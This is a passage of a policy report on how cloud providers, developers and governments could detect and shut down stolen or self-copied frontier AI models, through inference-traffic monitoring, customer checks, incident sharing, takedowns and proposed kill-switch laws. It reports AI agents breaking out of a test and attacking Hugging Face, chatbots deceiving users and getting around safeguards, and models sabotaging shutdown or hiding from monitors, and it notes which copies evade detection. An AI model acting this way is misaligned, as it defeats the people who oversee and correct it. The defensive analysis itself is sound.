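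People who collect publicly posted chatbot conversations could help find a rogue copy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects them to look for misbehaviour. In more than 183,000 conversations, it found 698 credible incidents of scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, including models deceiving users and getting around safeguards, according to Bollinger and colleagues. A developer could use such conversations to look for stolen weights, because they contain both the questions and the answers it needs to test whether its own model wrote the text. If a thief sold access to a stolen model as a cheap chatbot, a customer's post could expose it. Hidden instructions added by the seller would make the test less reliable, because they change which answers are likely.

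People who deal with a rogue copy could also report it to a public incident database. For agents running on private hardware, such reports may be the only record outsiders see. However, no government or company has committed to investigating them.

### Agents that rent their reasoning

The team's main recommendation for monitoring infrastructure is to watch traffic to commercial inference services. An agent's program may run on a laptop or a hijacked server, but if it relies on a closed frontier model, it must contact an inference service at every step. Few companies offer these services, so there are few destinations to watch. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

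However, the public can't see these lookups and connections, which are visible mainly to the inference service and whoever runs the networks in between. The team acknowledges that the method is close to signals intelligence, the interception of communications, and warns that software developers now send so much of the same traffic that volume alone reveals little.

A rogue copy has its own weights, so it doesn't need to send any such traffic. Bollinger and colleagues concede that an agent running a model entirely on its operator's hardware leaves almost no traces that outsiders can see. A copy on rented servers leaves bills and logs with its host, but anyone else would find it about as hard to detect as that agent.

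If the copy's agents ran on other machines, as the Toronto worm's agents did on many of the computers it infected, their connections to the server holding the weights might leave a trail. That server would not be on anyone's list of inference services, so an investigator would have to start from an infected machine and trace its connections back.

The team expects agents that buy inference to matter more than stolen weights. AI systems increasingly improve by doing more computing on each problem, and an agent can buy that computing through an ordinary account, sometimes under a pseudonym, without stealing weights or finding GPUs to run them. The cybersecurity director said running a frontier model takes at least 8 to 16 GPUs, and another interviewee said that models running on computers costing under $5,000 reason poorly.

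Prices support this view for a single agent. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could generate 5 million tokens a day for about $75. Eight B200s cost roughly $1,800 to $2,700 a day, so running a stolen model would be cheaper than buying tokens only if about 24 to 36 such agents shared it. Including charges for the text the agents read would lower that number.

But stolen weights are attractive mainly because they let a model run without an inference service that could cancel its account. The team may therefore be right about most rogue agents, but its method helps little with the ones that are hardest to stop. The need for data-centre hardware is a better argument for involving the companies that rent it out.

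### Checking who the customer is

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should act as intermediaries in AI regulation, because advanced AI needs a great deal of computing and providers already know much about who uses it. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify customers' activities and enforce rules. To verify a customer, a provider would check its identity, the type of work it is doing and how much computing it has used. The argument is strongest for training, because few customers order the thousands of chips that a frontier model requires, while a rogue copy might need only eight.

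The US proposal for customer checks mentioned earlier came from the Department of Commerce on 29 January 2024, under executive orders from January 2021 and October 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). The law firm Blank Rome divides the proposal into three parts. Providers would have to check the identity of foreign customers, much as banks check theirs. The department could restrict access for certain foreign persons or countries. Providers would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

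The identity check would apply to any foreign customer, however little computing it rents. The training report would apply only to large models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal left the Secretary of Commerce to define "large". The October 2023 order used an interim threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule would not require a report on a stolen copy, because the copy would be doing inference rather than training. Even if inference counted, the model of 1.05 trillion weights assumed earlier would take about 150 years to reach the threshold at 10,000 tokens a second. This assumes that the model uses all its weights for each token, which takes about two operations per weight.

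The threshold would have to be as low as one eight-GPU server to cover a single copy. The largest providers don't rent H200s in smaller amounts, so the rule would in effect cover every customer who rents those chips from them.

The rule still appears to be only a proposal in December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 blog post, described the final rule as still unpublished. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, which removed one of the proposal's two legal bases. VOVE ID adds that the department had made customer checks a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips by January 2026, but those conditions don't cover chips in American data centres.

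An early analysis by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, called the requirements potentially burdensome. It noted that the rule would also cover companies that speed up website delivery, relay internet traffic or look up internet addresses. A rule aimed at rogue copies could exclude these services and cover only large GPU servers. If each check cost $1,000, it would add 0.15% to the price of renting eight B200s for a year but about 8% to the price of renting them for a week, so the burden would fall mainly on short rentals.

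Limiting the rule this way would also reduce the loss of privacy. Students and small businesses renting ordinary machines could remain as anonymous as they are now, since those machines couldn't run a frontier model. GPU customers would still have to give the provider identity documents, which criminals might steal.

A thief could pass an identity check by using a shell company whose registered owner is paid to sign the papers. The provider would still have a name and documents, so if it found a stolen model, other providers could search for accounts with the same owner. Defenders need such links to find every copy. But the proposal covers only foreign customers, so a thief with a convincing American front company might avoid the check.

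Hijacked accounts pass identity checks because the customer is genuine. Verification would at least give the provider a reliable contact who could say whether the company had ordered a GPU server, but the provider would still need a reason to call. Stricter checks on new accounts could also make hijacked accounts more attractive to thieves.

### Passing on a warning

In the earlier example, knowing the date of the theft cut a provider's search from 100,000 workloads to 500. For providers to narrow their searches this way, the developer would have to alert every company that might be hosting the copy, preferably within hours, and give them hashes of the weights.

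OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI has confirmed that it takes part. The exchange does not cover stolen weights, but the forum could be a useful channel for news of a theft because Google and Microsoft also run large clouds. Specialist GPU providers and resellers would probably have to hear of a theft in some other way.

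The most detailed new proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation published the draft for public comment on 4 August 2026, in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Hugging Face, NVIDIA and several security and software companies wrote it. All belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations. Amazon, which owns the cloud provider AWS, joined the alliance the same day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

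SAFE, described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), would collect incident reports rather than track agents as they run. Members would report an AI system that entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorised. They would also report some near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, agents' actions and credentials.

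Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also mentions a 72-hour deadline for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

These rules suit a stolen model less well than an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which each company held part of the evidence. If a spy copies the weights from a laptop, no AI system has broken into anything, so the triggers Axios describes might not apply. The host of a copy that pays its bills and attacks nobody has no incident to report. Even a developer that discovers the theft may not know which provider to notify as an "affected organisation". The reporting deadline is also long. A developer that discovered a theft on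 a Thursday would have until the following Wednesday to send its first report to SAFE, but the weights could move to another provider in 14 minutes on a 10 Gbit/s link.

Participation in SAFE would be voluntary, and Axios reports that it offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive reported on the draft, so SAFE would have lacked the two developers whose models were involved in the summer's break-ins. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, not a working service.

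OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter that more than 100 organisations published on 27 August. It asks governments to coordinate cyber defence and share intelligence, but commits nobody to a specific sum, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* proposes standard identifiers for agents, registries of models and automatic containment. A rogue copy would have no reason to carry a genuine identifier, but if most legitimate agents had one, a provider or website could question those that did not.

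A developer would also need to reach many companies quickly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a similar problem for researchers who find a flaw shared by several AI systems. Reporting it to a dozen organisations can take a day or more, because each has its own form. After a theft, the developer might have to contact large providers, GPU specialists, resellers and marketplaces, including some it had never dealt with. A shared emergency contact list, with someone on call at each company, would be a simpler first step than a new detector.

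## What can a provider switch off, and what holds it back?

A provider that finds a rogue copy on its own hardware can stop it within minutes, because the control plane that starts machines can also stop them. It is harder to stop every part of the copy without losing evidence or shutting down somebody else's service. No provider has described taking down a stolen frontier model. The closest evidence comes from lawsuits against criminals who misused Microsoft's cloud and from two cases in which Google Cloud cut off a customer by mistake.

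### Before anything stops

A takedown starts with confirming the finding. Only about one in 3,100 alarms from the detector considered earlier would be correct, so someone has to check the alarm against other evidence, such as a match with the developer's hashes. The provider could also ask the customer, but this would warn a customer who is the thief. Asking is sensible if the customer may be the victim of a hijacking, as long as the provider calls a number that was on file before the break-in, because the intruder may be reading the account's email.

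Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a case against a group that misused its AI services, describes how the company checks for abuse of the OpenAI models it hosts. Software classifies the text and images and looks for suspicious patterns, and authorised employees may then review whatever it flags. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Employees can review flagged content because Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. A provider that only rents out a machine has no such record of what a model running on it writes.

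A provider that suspends accounts without a human check can cut off legitimate customers for hours. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, rents some of its machines from Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, an automated Google action suspended Railway's account and many others without warning. Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) calls the suspension incorrect. Google restored access to the account within about ten minutes, but Railway's outage lasted around eight hours. Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ (2026) reported on the case.

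Once the finding is firm, the provider should preserve the evidence before it stops the machine. Stopping it erases ordinary and GPU memory, and on many cloud servers it also erases the local disk, where a thief might well keep the weights. A provider such as AWS can't read its customers' memory anyway, but it can save the control-plane logs, the payment records and a list of the addresses the machine exchanged large amounts of data with. The weights may have come from one of those addresses and been sent on to another.

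If the provider also copies the disks, it creates another copy of the stolen model. Someone has to keep that copy encrypted and away from the suspect account, and decide when to destroy it.

### Cutting the copy off

The gentlest way to interrupt a rogue copy is to disconnect its machine from the network and leave it running. The copy can no longer send out its weights or control agents on other machines, and its memory stays intact in case an investigator finds a lawful way to read it. But the operator will notice at once, and any copies elsewhere will keep running.

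A provider that needs time to look for those other copies could slow the connection instead. At 10 megabits per second, the 1.05 TB weights file assumed earlier would take almost ten days to transfer out, compared with 14 minutes on a fast link. The copy's ordinary output would hardly be affected, since even 10,000 tokens a second needs only about 0.3 megabits per second. The operator might therefore notice nothing until they tried to move the file. The copy could keep doing harm in the meantime, so slowing the connection is more suitable for a copy that writes text than for one whose agents are attacking a hospital.

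Revoking credentials comes next. This prevents the intruder from ordering more machines, but it doesn't stop a program that is already running. Some credentials are temporary passes that remain valid for hours after the password has changed, so the provider has to cancel those separately. If the provider stops the machines before revoking the credentials, the intruder can start new machines.

Even after that, the machines may not stay off. Many customers set up automatic scaling, which replaces a machine that disappears, and a scheduled job or a saved machine image can bring the copy back the next night. The provider has to disable these before it stops the machines, and should keep checking for weeks afterwards because an overlooked backdoor account may go unused for that long.

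### Acting on one account too soon

In July 2024, a Microsoft team found that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key and soon saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft. Revoking the first key was reasonable because it was being used to cause harm, but this did little to hinder the group responsible.

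The problem was larger with Fox Tempest, a criminal service that made malware look like trustworthy software by using code-signing certificates, digital credentials used to verify a program's origin. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026) reports Microsoft's allegation that two people created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to obtain the certificates, using shell companies and forged government IDs to pass identity checks. Microsoft revoked over 200 certificates in October 2025, but the operation continued. By May 2026, Microsoft had revoked more than a thousand, according to its *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026).

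Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that, as Microsoft closed accounts, the operators moved to virtual machines at other companies in February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) names Cloudzy as one of the hosts. A thief with a stolen model could make the same move but would have to find an available eight-GPU server, which would take longer and cost more than renting the ordinary machines that Fox Tempest needed.

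It therefore makes sense for the provider to look for related accounts before stopping the first one, and then to stop them all together. It can search for accounts that share a payment card, a company director, a login address or a machine image. But it can't delay the shutdown indefinitely, and it can search only among its own customers. Asking other providers takes time and increases the risk that someone tips off the thief.

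### Deleting the files

Stopping the machines leaves the weights in storage, so the provider still has to find every disk, snapshot and backup that contains them. A mistake at this stage can be much worse than a mistaken suspension, as UniSuper's experience shows.

In May 2024, the online services of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, failed because Google Cloud had deleted the environment they ran in. The fund managed over $135 billion (in Australian dollars) for more than 647,000 members as of 31 March, according to a joint statement by the two companies that UniSuper (2024) published on 8 May. Capital Brief's *Google accidentally deletes UniSuper's cloud subscription* gave lower figures, 615,000 members and $124 billion, but the joint statement is the better source because it gives the fund's own numbers for a stated date.

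The statement is less reliable on what Google deleted. It says that UniSuper had duplicate systems in "two geographies" and that the deletion removed both. Google Cloud's later review, *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), says that the incident affected one region, and one of several private clouds that UniSuper had there, spread across two zones. UniSuper's website refers readers to this review as a clarification, so the review is probably right. It also says that UniSuper's account and other private clouds survived, although an expert quoted in IT Brew's *Google Cloud accidentally deletes Australian customer's account* (2024) spoke of an "entire cloud account" being deleted.

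In early 2023, Google staff set up UniSuper's private cloud with an internal tool and left one setting blank. The tool filled in a fixed term of one year, after which the system deleted the environment automatically. UniSuper received no warning because Google's software sent notices only for deletions that a customer had requested. The online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, and Google and UniSuper had to restore hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications.

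The pension fund UniSuper recovered largely because the deletion had not reached its backups, some of which were in Google's separate storage service in the same region and others with another company. A team removing a stolen model could likewise delete a whole environment, including the duplicates in a second zone, and still leave a complete set of weights in a separate storage service in the same region or with a company it didn't know about.

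In a hijacked account, the victim's backup software may have copied the weights along with the victim's own files. Deleting all the backups would remove the weights, but the victim may need those backups to recover, as UniSuper did. It is safer to lock the backups against unsupervised restores, search them for the weights and delete only those. The search may be slow, because backup software often compresses files and splits them into pieces, so the weights can't be found by matching a hash of the whole file.

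Google lists "soft delete" among its safeguards, which hides deleted items for a time before erasing them so that staff can undo a mistake. A takedown team should want this protection, but the weights still exist until that period ends, and anyone with sufficient rights in the account might restore them.

### What the contracts allow

Providers give themselves wide powers to suspend customers. AWS's customer agreement, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, lets AWS suspend some or all of a customer's services as soon as it gives notice. AWS must first reasonably determine that use of the services poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, could harm AWS's systems or another customer's, or could expose AWS to liability. It can also suspend services if the customer or one of its users materially breaches the agreement.

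Oracle's suspension clause for its NetSuite business software, from Law Insider's collection of sample contracts, requires only that Oracle "believes" one of the clause's grounds applies. But Oracle also promises advance notice where practicable and lawful, and reasonable efforts to restore the service. Sinnet, the separate company that operates AWS's Beijing region, has a clause giving customers two business days to remove prohibited content.

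| Terms | Grounds | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| AWS customer agreement | Security risk, harm to other customers, possible liability, material breach | Notice, with immediate effect |
| Oracle, NetSuite software | Significant threat to the service or its data, illegal use, breach of the acceptable-use policy | In advance where practicable and lawful |
| Microsoft, hosted OpenAI models | Confirmed abuse | Email and usually a chance to explain |
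| Sinnet, prohibited content | Unlawful or infringing content, or a material breach of the terms | Two business days to remove it |

A rogue copy would probably fall under several of these grounds, but the provider's choice of ground affects how much time the thief has to move the weights. If the provider treated them as infringing content under terms like Sinnet's, a notice sent on a Friday would give the thief until the following Tuesday to comply, enough time to transfer the weights to another company hundreds of times. If it treated the copy as a security risk under terms like AWS's, it could suspend the account when it gave notice.

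The main contractual limit is probably the requirement in AWS's terms that the company "reasonably determine" a risk. A match with hashes the developer supplied would easily meet that requirement, but a telemetry alarm that is usually wrong would not be enough by itself.

A victim of hijacking gets little protection from these terms. AWS generally holds customers responsible for what happens in their accounts, so it could suspend a hospital for what an intruder had done. The grounds for suspension concern the risk, the breach or AWS's exposure, not how important the customer's service is to the public. Customers receive no service credits while suspended, and AWS may end the agreement if they leave a fixable problem unresolved for 30 days. AWS's acceptable-use policy sets no minimum notice period or formal appeal process, according to ConductAtlas.

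Providers have a commercial reason to use these powers sparingly. After the suspension in May, Railway announced plans to keep Google Cloud only as a backup for the part of its network that carries customers' traffic. InfoQ reports that one of Railway's customers had already made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. A provider that took a customer offline on weak evidence could expect other customers to leave too, and it would weigh that against the risk of letting a rogue copy run for another day.

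### Stopping part of a customer's service

Closing a thief's own account harms nobody else, but the harm from a shutdown in a hospital's hijacked account depends on where the intruder put the model. If the intruder started a new GPU server, the provider can stop that server and leave the appointment system and patient records running on theirs. Under its contract, AWS can suspend any portion of the services. If the intruder took over a server that the hospital uses to analyse scans, stopping it also stops the scan analysis. Ending only the intruder's program might be enough, but the provider generally can't do that from outside because the customer controls the operating system. The hospital's own engineers would have to do it.

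Cutting off an intruder without disrupting the customer is harder with credentials than with machines. The intruder may have stolen the same key that a hospital's booking software uses to reach its database, so cancelling the key locks out both. The provider can issue a new key quickly, but someone at the hospital must put it into every program that used the old one. If the provider can't reach anyone there at night, it has to either cause an outage or leave the intruder with a working key.

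Railway's experience also suggests that neither the provider nor the customer will always know which systems depend on which. Railway had spread its systems over several zones, on hardware rented from Google and AWS and on its own machines. Its engineers had tested the network by switching parts of it off. After Google suspended the account, the programs on AWS and on Railway's own machines kept running, but the equipment that directed visitors to them depended on a list held at Google. It worked for a while from saved copies. As those expired, all of Railway's services became unreachable in every region, including those that ran outside Google.

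The engineers who built the system missed this dependency, so a provider's emergency staff are unlikely to find a similar one in a hospital's account by looking at a list of machines. To check for one, the provider could disconnect one machine for a minute while the hospital's staff watch, and reconnect it if something important fails.

Restoring a whole account is much less predictable. Google restored Railway's access to its account at 22:29 UTC, but the first disk came back 40 minutes later, and the network did not carry visitors' traffic again until 01:38. Railway then had to restart its services in stages to avoid overloading them, and GitHub, which many of its users log in with, began limiting Railway's requests because so many arrived at once. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* reports an employee's complaint that Google took nearly an hour to engage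 with the problem, although Railway's own timeline shows its account manager involved within minutes. Even a suspension that the provider reversed almost immediately could disrupt most of a hospital's working day.

### What a provider gains by going to court

A provider can stop a machine it owns without a court order if its contract with the customer allows it. Going to court helps when part of the operation runs elsewhere or when the provider wants to know who is behind it.

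The stolen key of July 2024 led to such a case. According to the complaint, members of a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected Microsoft customers' keys, built software that used them to reach the hosted OpenAI models, and sold access to others. The software sent requests through a service run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and saved the resulting images on an Amazon computer in Virginia. One member also appeared to be using stolen Google credentials. Microsoft could replace its customers' keys, and says doing so ended their misuse in September 2024. It had no control over the website, the Amazon computer or the Google accounts.

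Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website that the group relied on. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft could also redirect the website's traffic to its own investigators, demand information from others sooner than usual, and have evidence preserved at the places that hosted the group's systems. By February 2025, it had named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

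Some of the information came from the group itself. When the court papers became public, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and several people wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. This is better evidence that publicity can produce leads than that legal action deters abuse, although Microsoft presents it as proof of deterrence. The complaint alleges that the group continued its scheme until at least January 2025 and would probably resume its attacks if it obtained more keys.

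The lawsuit was also slow, filed almost five months after Microsoft found the first stolen key. A stolen model could have changed hosts many times by then. Investigators could use the same powers to trace a copy's operators and the other hosting they had rented, but someone would have to cut off the copy before the case began. An unattended copy would also yield fewer of the leads that helped Microsoft, because there would be no people running it to inform on each other.

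In the Fox Tempest case, the court accepted that Microsoft's own measures had failed. Its order of 22 May 2026 required the host Cloudzy and GoDaddy, which registers web addresses, to keep one of the operation's web addresses out of the defendants' hands. The order also aimed to preserve the virtual machines at Cloudzy. A similar order could preserve disks holding a stolen model at a host that had no contract with the developer. Microsoft describes the disruption of cybercrime as "often continuous, not one-and-done" in its introduction to a timeline of its Digital Crimes Unit's operations.

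### Machines out of reach

The company that owns a machine may have no contract with whoever is using it. Under a sample reseller contract in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, AWS may immediately suspend the accounts through which a reseller's customer uses AWS services. AWS then notifies the reseller, who alone is responsible for telling the customer. A hospital that rented its servers this way might see its systems fail before anyone told it about the suspension.

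A reseller can often act more precisely than the owner of the hardware. If one of Railway's customers ran a stolen model, Google might not know which customer it was. AWS requires customers to suspend their own users immediately once they know of a violation, so AWS could report the stolen model to a reseller and let the reseller remove the user. This works only if the reseller is honest and responds quickly. A thief who set up as a reseller would receive the warning directly.

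Customers may also keep part of their cloud on their own premises. Microsoft's complaint describes hybrid systems that combine its public cloud with hardware the customer runs. Microsoft could cancel such a customer's credentials and cut off its own services, but a model already loaded on the customer's GPUs would keep running without them. To stop it, someone would have to get a legal order or persuade the customer to unplug the machine.

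A single cloud brand can have different operators in different countries. Sinnet operates the AWS Beijing region under its own terms, so a developer's theft report to AWS would not cover that region, and Sinnet would have to make its own decision.

Some hosts don't cooperate with takedown requests. Dish Network, an American television company, accused the Ukrainian host Virtual Systems of advertising that it did not comply with US copyright law and of failing to respond to hundreds of takedown notices. Virtual Systems didn't answer the lawsuit either, so in November 2025 a US court awarded Dish $42 million by default, as Bloomberg Law's *Dish Gets $42 Million Default Win in Ukraine Server Piracy Case* (2025) reports, but a money judgment does not switch off a server. The case concerned pirated television, which needs no GPUs. To run frontier models, a host would have to buy expensive hardware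 for customers who might disappear, though this could still be worthwhile if a thief paid the rent in advance.

When a host refuses to help, companies often go after its customers' domain names instead. In a case against another group of malware operators, Microsoft sought an order directed at the companies that register and manage the group's domain names. Losing its domain would make it harder for a stolen model to sell chatbot access to the public, but would make little difference to a copy whose agents connected to it by its numerical internet address. The developer could then ask the network companies that carry the host's traffic to block that address, but the host could assign the copy a new one. Blocking all of the host's addresses would be more effective, but would also cut off all its other customers.

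## What can governments order to be shut down?

A host that ignores a developer's takedown request may still have to obey its own government. But most of the shutdown powers that governments used or debated in 2026 are for cases where a developer's own service becomes dangerous. How useful they are against a rogue copy depends largely on who receives the order. The developer can't switch off a copy on another company's servers, but the owner of those servers can, even if it had nothing to do with the model.

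### The export order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government used export law against Anthropic's newest models. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline because of their advanced hacking abilities, and export rules were an awkward way to do it.

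The British MP Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, described the decision more narrowly. On 16 June, she mentioned a recent US decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, according to the official record of the debate, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Both accounts could be right. An AI service usually has a customer's email address and payment details but not their nationality, so a developer that had to exclude foreign nationals might switch a model off for everyone until it could check.

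Lieu was also using the order to argue for a purpose-built shutdown law, and Onwurah to argue that Britain should rely less on American technology. Neither account gives the order's duration. The UK's AI Security Institute used Mythos 5 in its July exercise, so the order had presumably ended by then or allowed an exception.

Export law controls who may receive a technology. A government can use it to restrict which foreign customers a developer serves, but someone running stolen weights doesn't need the developer to grant access. If export controls cover the weights, taking them abroad without a licence would be an offence. Prosecutors could then charge the thief, but that would not stop the copy from running.

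### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would create a power written specifically for AI. Congressman Lieu introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to take such steps in an emergency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first.

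The press release describes the companies concerned as developers, but the bill's definition doesn't depend on who trained the model. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that includes one.
- It makes the AI system available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the AI system in the previous calendar year.

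The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

These conditions leave gaps even when nobody has stolen a model. A new company with a very capable model might have had no sales last year. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model with no outside customers. If the conditions apply to each model separately, the bill would not have covered OpenAI for that model.

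The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Unintended conduct by an AI system counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction also counts, as does hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The last type is loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

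Since access alone is enough, the government could in principle act before a model had copied itself. But it would first have to find out, and a company would have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August, 27 days after the agents reached the internet.

The Hugging Face attack might not count as a covered incident, although Lieu's office presents the bill partly as a response to it. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. The government could reply that an attack on another company's production servers is no longer part of a test. The bill's definition of red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment supports that reply, but the bill doesn't define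 "other structured testing", so a company contesting an order could still argue that the exclusion applies.

The definition of loss of control fits theft by a human even less well. If a spy copies the weights and uses the model to write malware, the model is doing what its operator wants, so it has not pursued an unintended goal. The government might have to wait for another trigger, such as $100 million in damage, and then argue that the damage was unintended because the developer never wanted it, even if the spy did.

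### How an order would work

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider a graduated scheme in which a company might slow a model, disable one capability, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version before shutting the model down. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

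After receiving an order, the company would have to notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, for example by inspecting the site or examining telemetry. The company would also have to preserve the weights, which the developer would need to identify copies after a theft.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and no reply would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore keep a service offline for a week before the company had an answer. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and gives customers who depend on the service no right to petition.

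Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million for other violations. A company that only just met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from the model, so the maximum fine would be almost 15 times that amount. The Secretary could fine a company only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but few companies would want to let the potential fine grow while they waited.

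These powers would work well against a rogue copy on the developer's own machines but would do little about a copy elsewhere. The developer could obey the order and switch off a service that millions of people use while the stolen copy kept running. Shutting down the original might still be worthwhile if it was making more copies or helping existing ones, but otherwise the order would mainly harm the developer's customers.

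The bill's investigative powers might be more useful in that case. The Secretary could subpoena testimony and documents, and the text doesn't limit that power to covered companies. So a cloud provider might have to hand over account and payment records even if the Secretary could not order it to stop a machine.

### Could a cloud provider be covered?

The bill would probably cover some cloud providers for the AI services they themselves sell. For example, if Microsoft earned enough from an OpenAI model it hosts, the Secretary could order Microsoft to stop offering the model, even though OpenAI trained it.

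Renting a server to a thief is different because, in ordinary language, the thief operates the stolen model and the provider operates the server. A government lawyer might argue that the provider's cloud is a larger system that includes the model, but the provider isn't offering the model to anyone and earns very little from hosting it. If each copy runs on eight B200s rented for about $667,000 a year, a provider would have to host roughly 750 copies to earn $500 million in rent.

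The case would be less clear if the provider already sold the same model. Suppose someone ran stolen OpenAI weights on a server rented from Microsoft. If the bill covered Microsoft for that model, an order to shut it down might apply to every instance on Microsoft's machines, including one that a customer had started. But the bill refers to a covered technology "of such covered entity", which suggests that the order would apply only to the company's own service. Even under the broader reading, an order could not be used this way at a specialist GPU provider that sells no models.

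The department could try to settle the question itself, since Lieu's bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. But a rule covering every company that rents out GPUs would stretch a definition based on selling AI, and a provider could challenge it in court. It would be safer for Congress to add a separate power to order whoever controls the hardware to stop a particular copy. That power would need its own safeguards for other customers, because the present ones are designed for cases where the company receiving the order runs the dangerous model.

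### A British proposal to shut down data centres

In Britain, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have allowed later regulations to give a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or AI systems running in one, during an emergency. The bill updates the country's cybersecurity rules for essential services and their suppliers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the amendment, and eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru.

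The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the security or operation of a relevant computer system had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

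NC12 suits a stolen model better than the American bill in two respects. The data centre's operator would have to comply regardless of who had trained the model, and the order would apply whether a human thief or the model itself was in control, because the cause could be "autonomous or non-autonomous".

However, the wording could exclude the most likely kind of rogue copy. The emergency must involve an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre. NC12 defines this as a system made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers and operators of essential services. A stolen model sold as a popular chatbot could qualify, but a copy that worked only for its thief, or only for its own agents, probably would not, even if it was attacking the power grid. The minister could not avoid this problem by shutting down the whole data centre, because the definition of an emergency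 depends on the same phrase.

The power also would not cover a copy that paid its bills and caused no visible harm, because there would be no emergency. This limit is easier to defend, since shutting down a data centre would interrupt many other customers, and a minister who could order a shutdown on suspicion alone could cause more damage than the copy.

Sobel's text did not require the minister to try stopping one AI system before closing a whole data centre. The narrower measure might not always be available. If a cloud company rents space in somebody else's building, the building's operator could cut the power to a room, but only the cloud company could use its control plane to pick out one tenant's machine.

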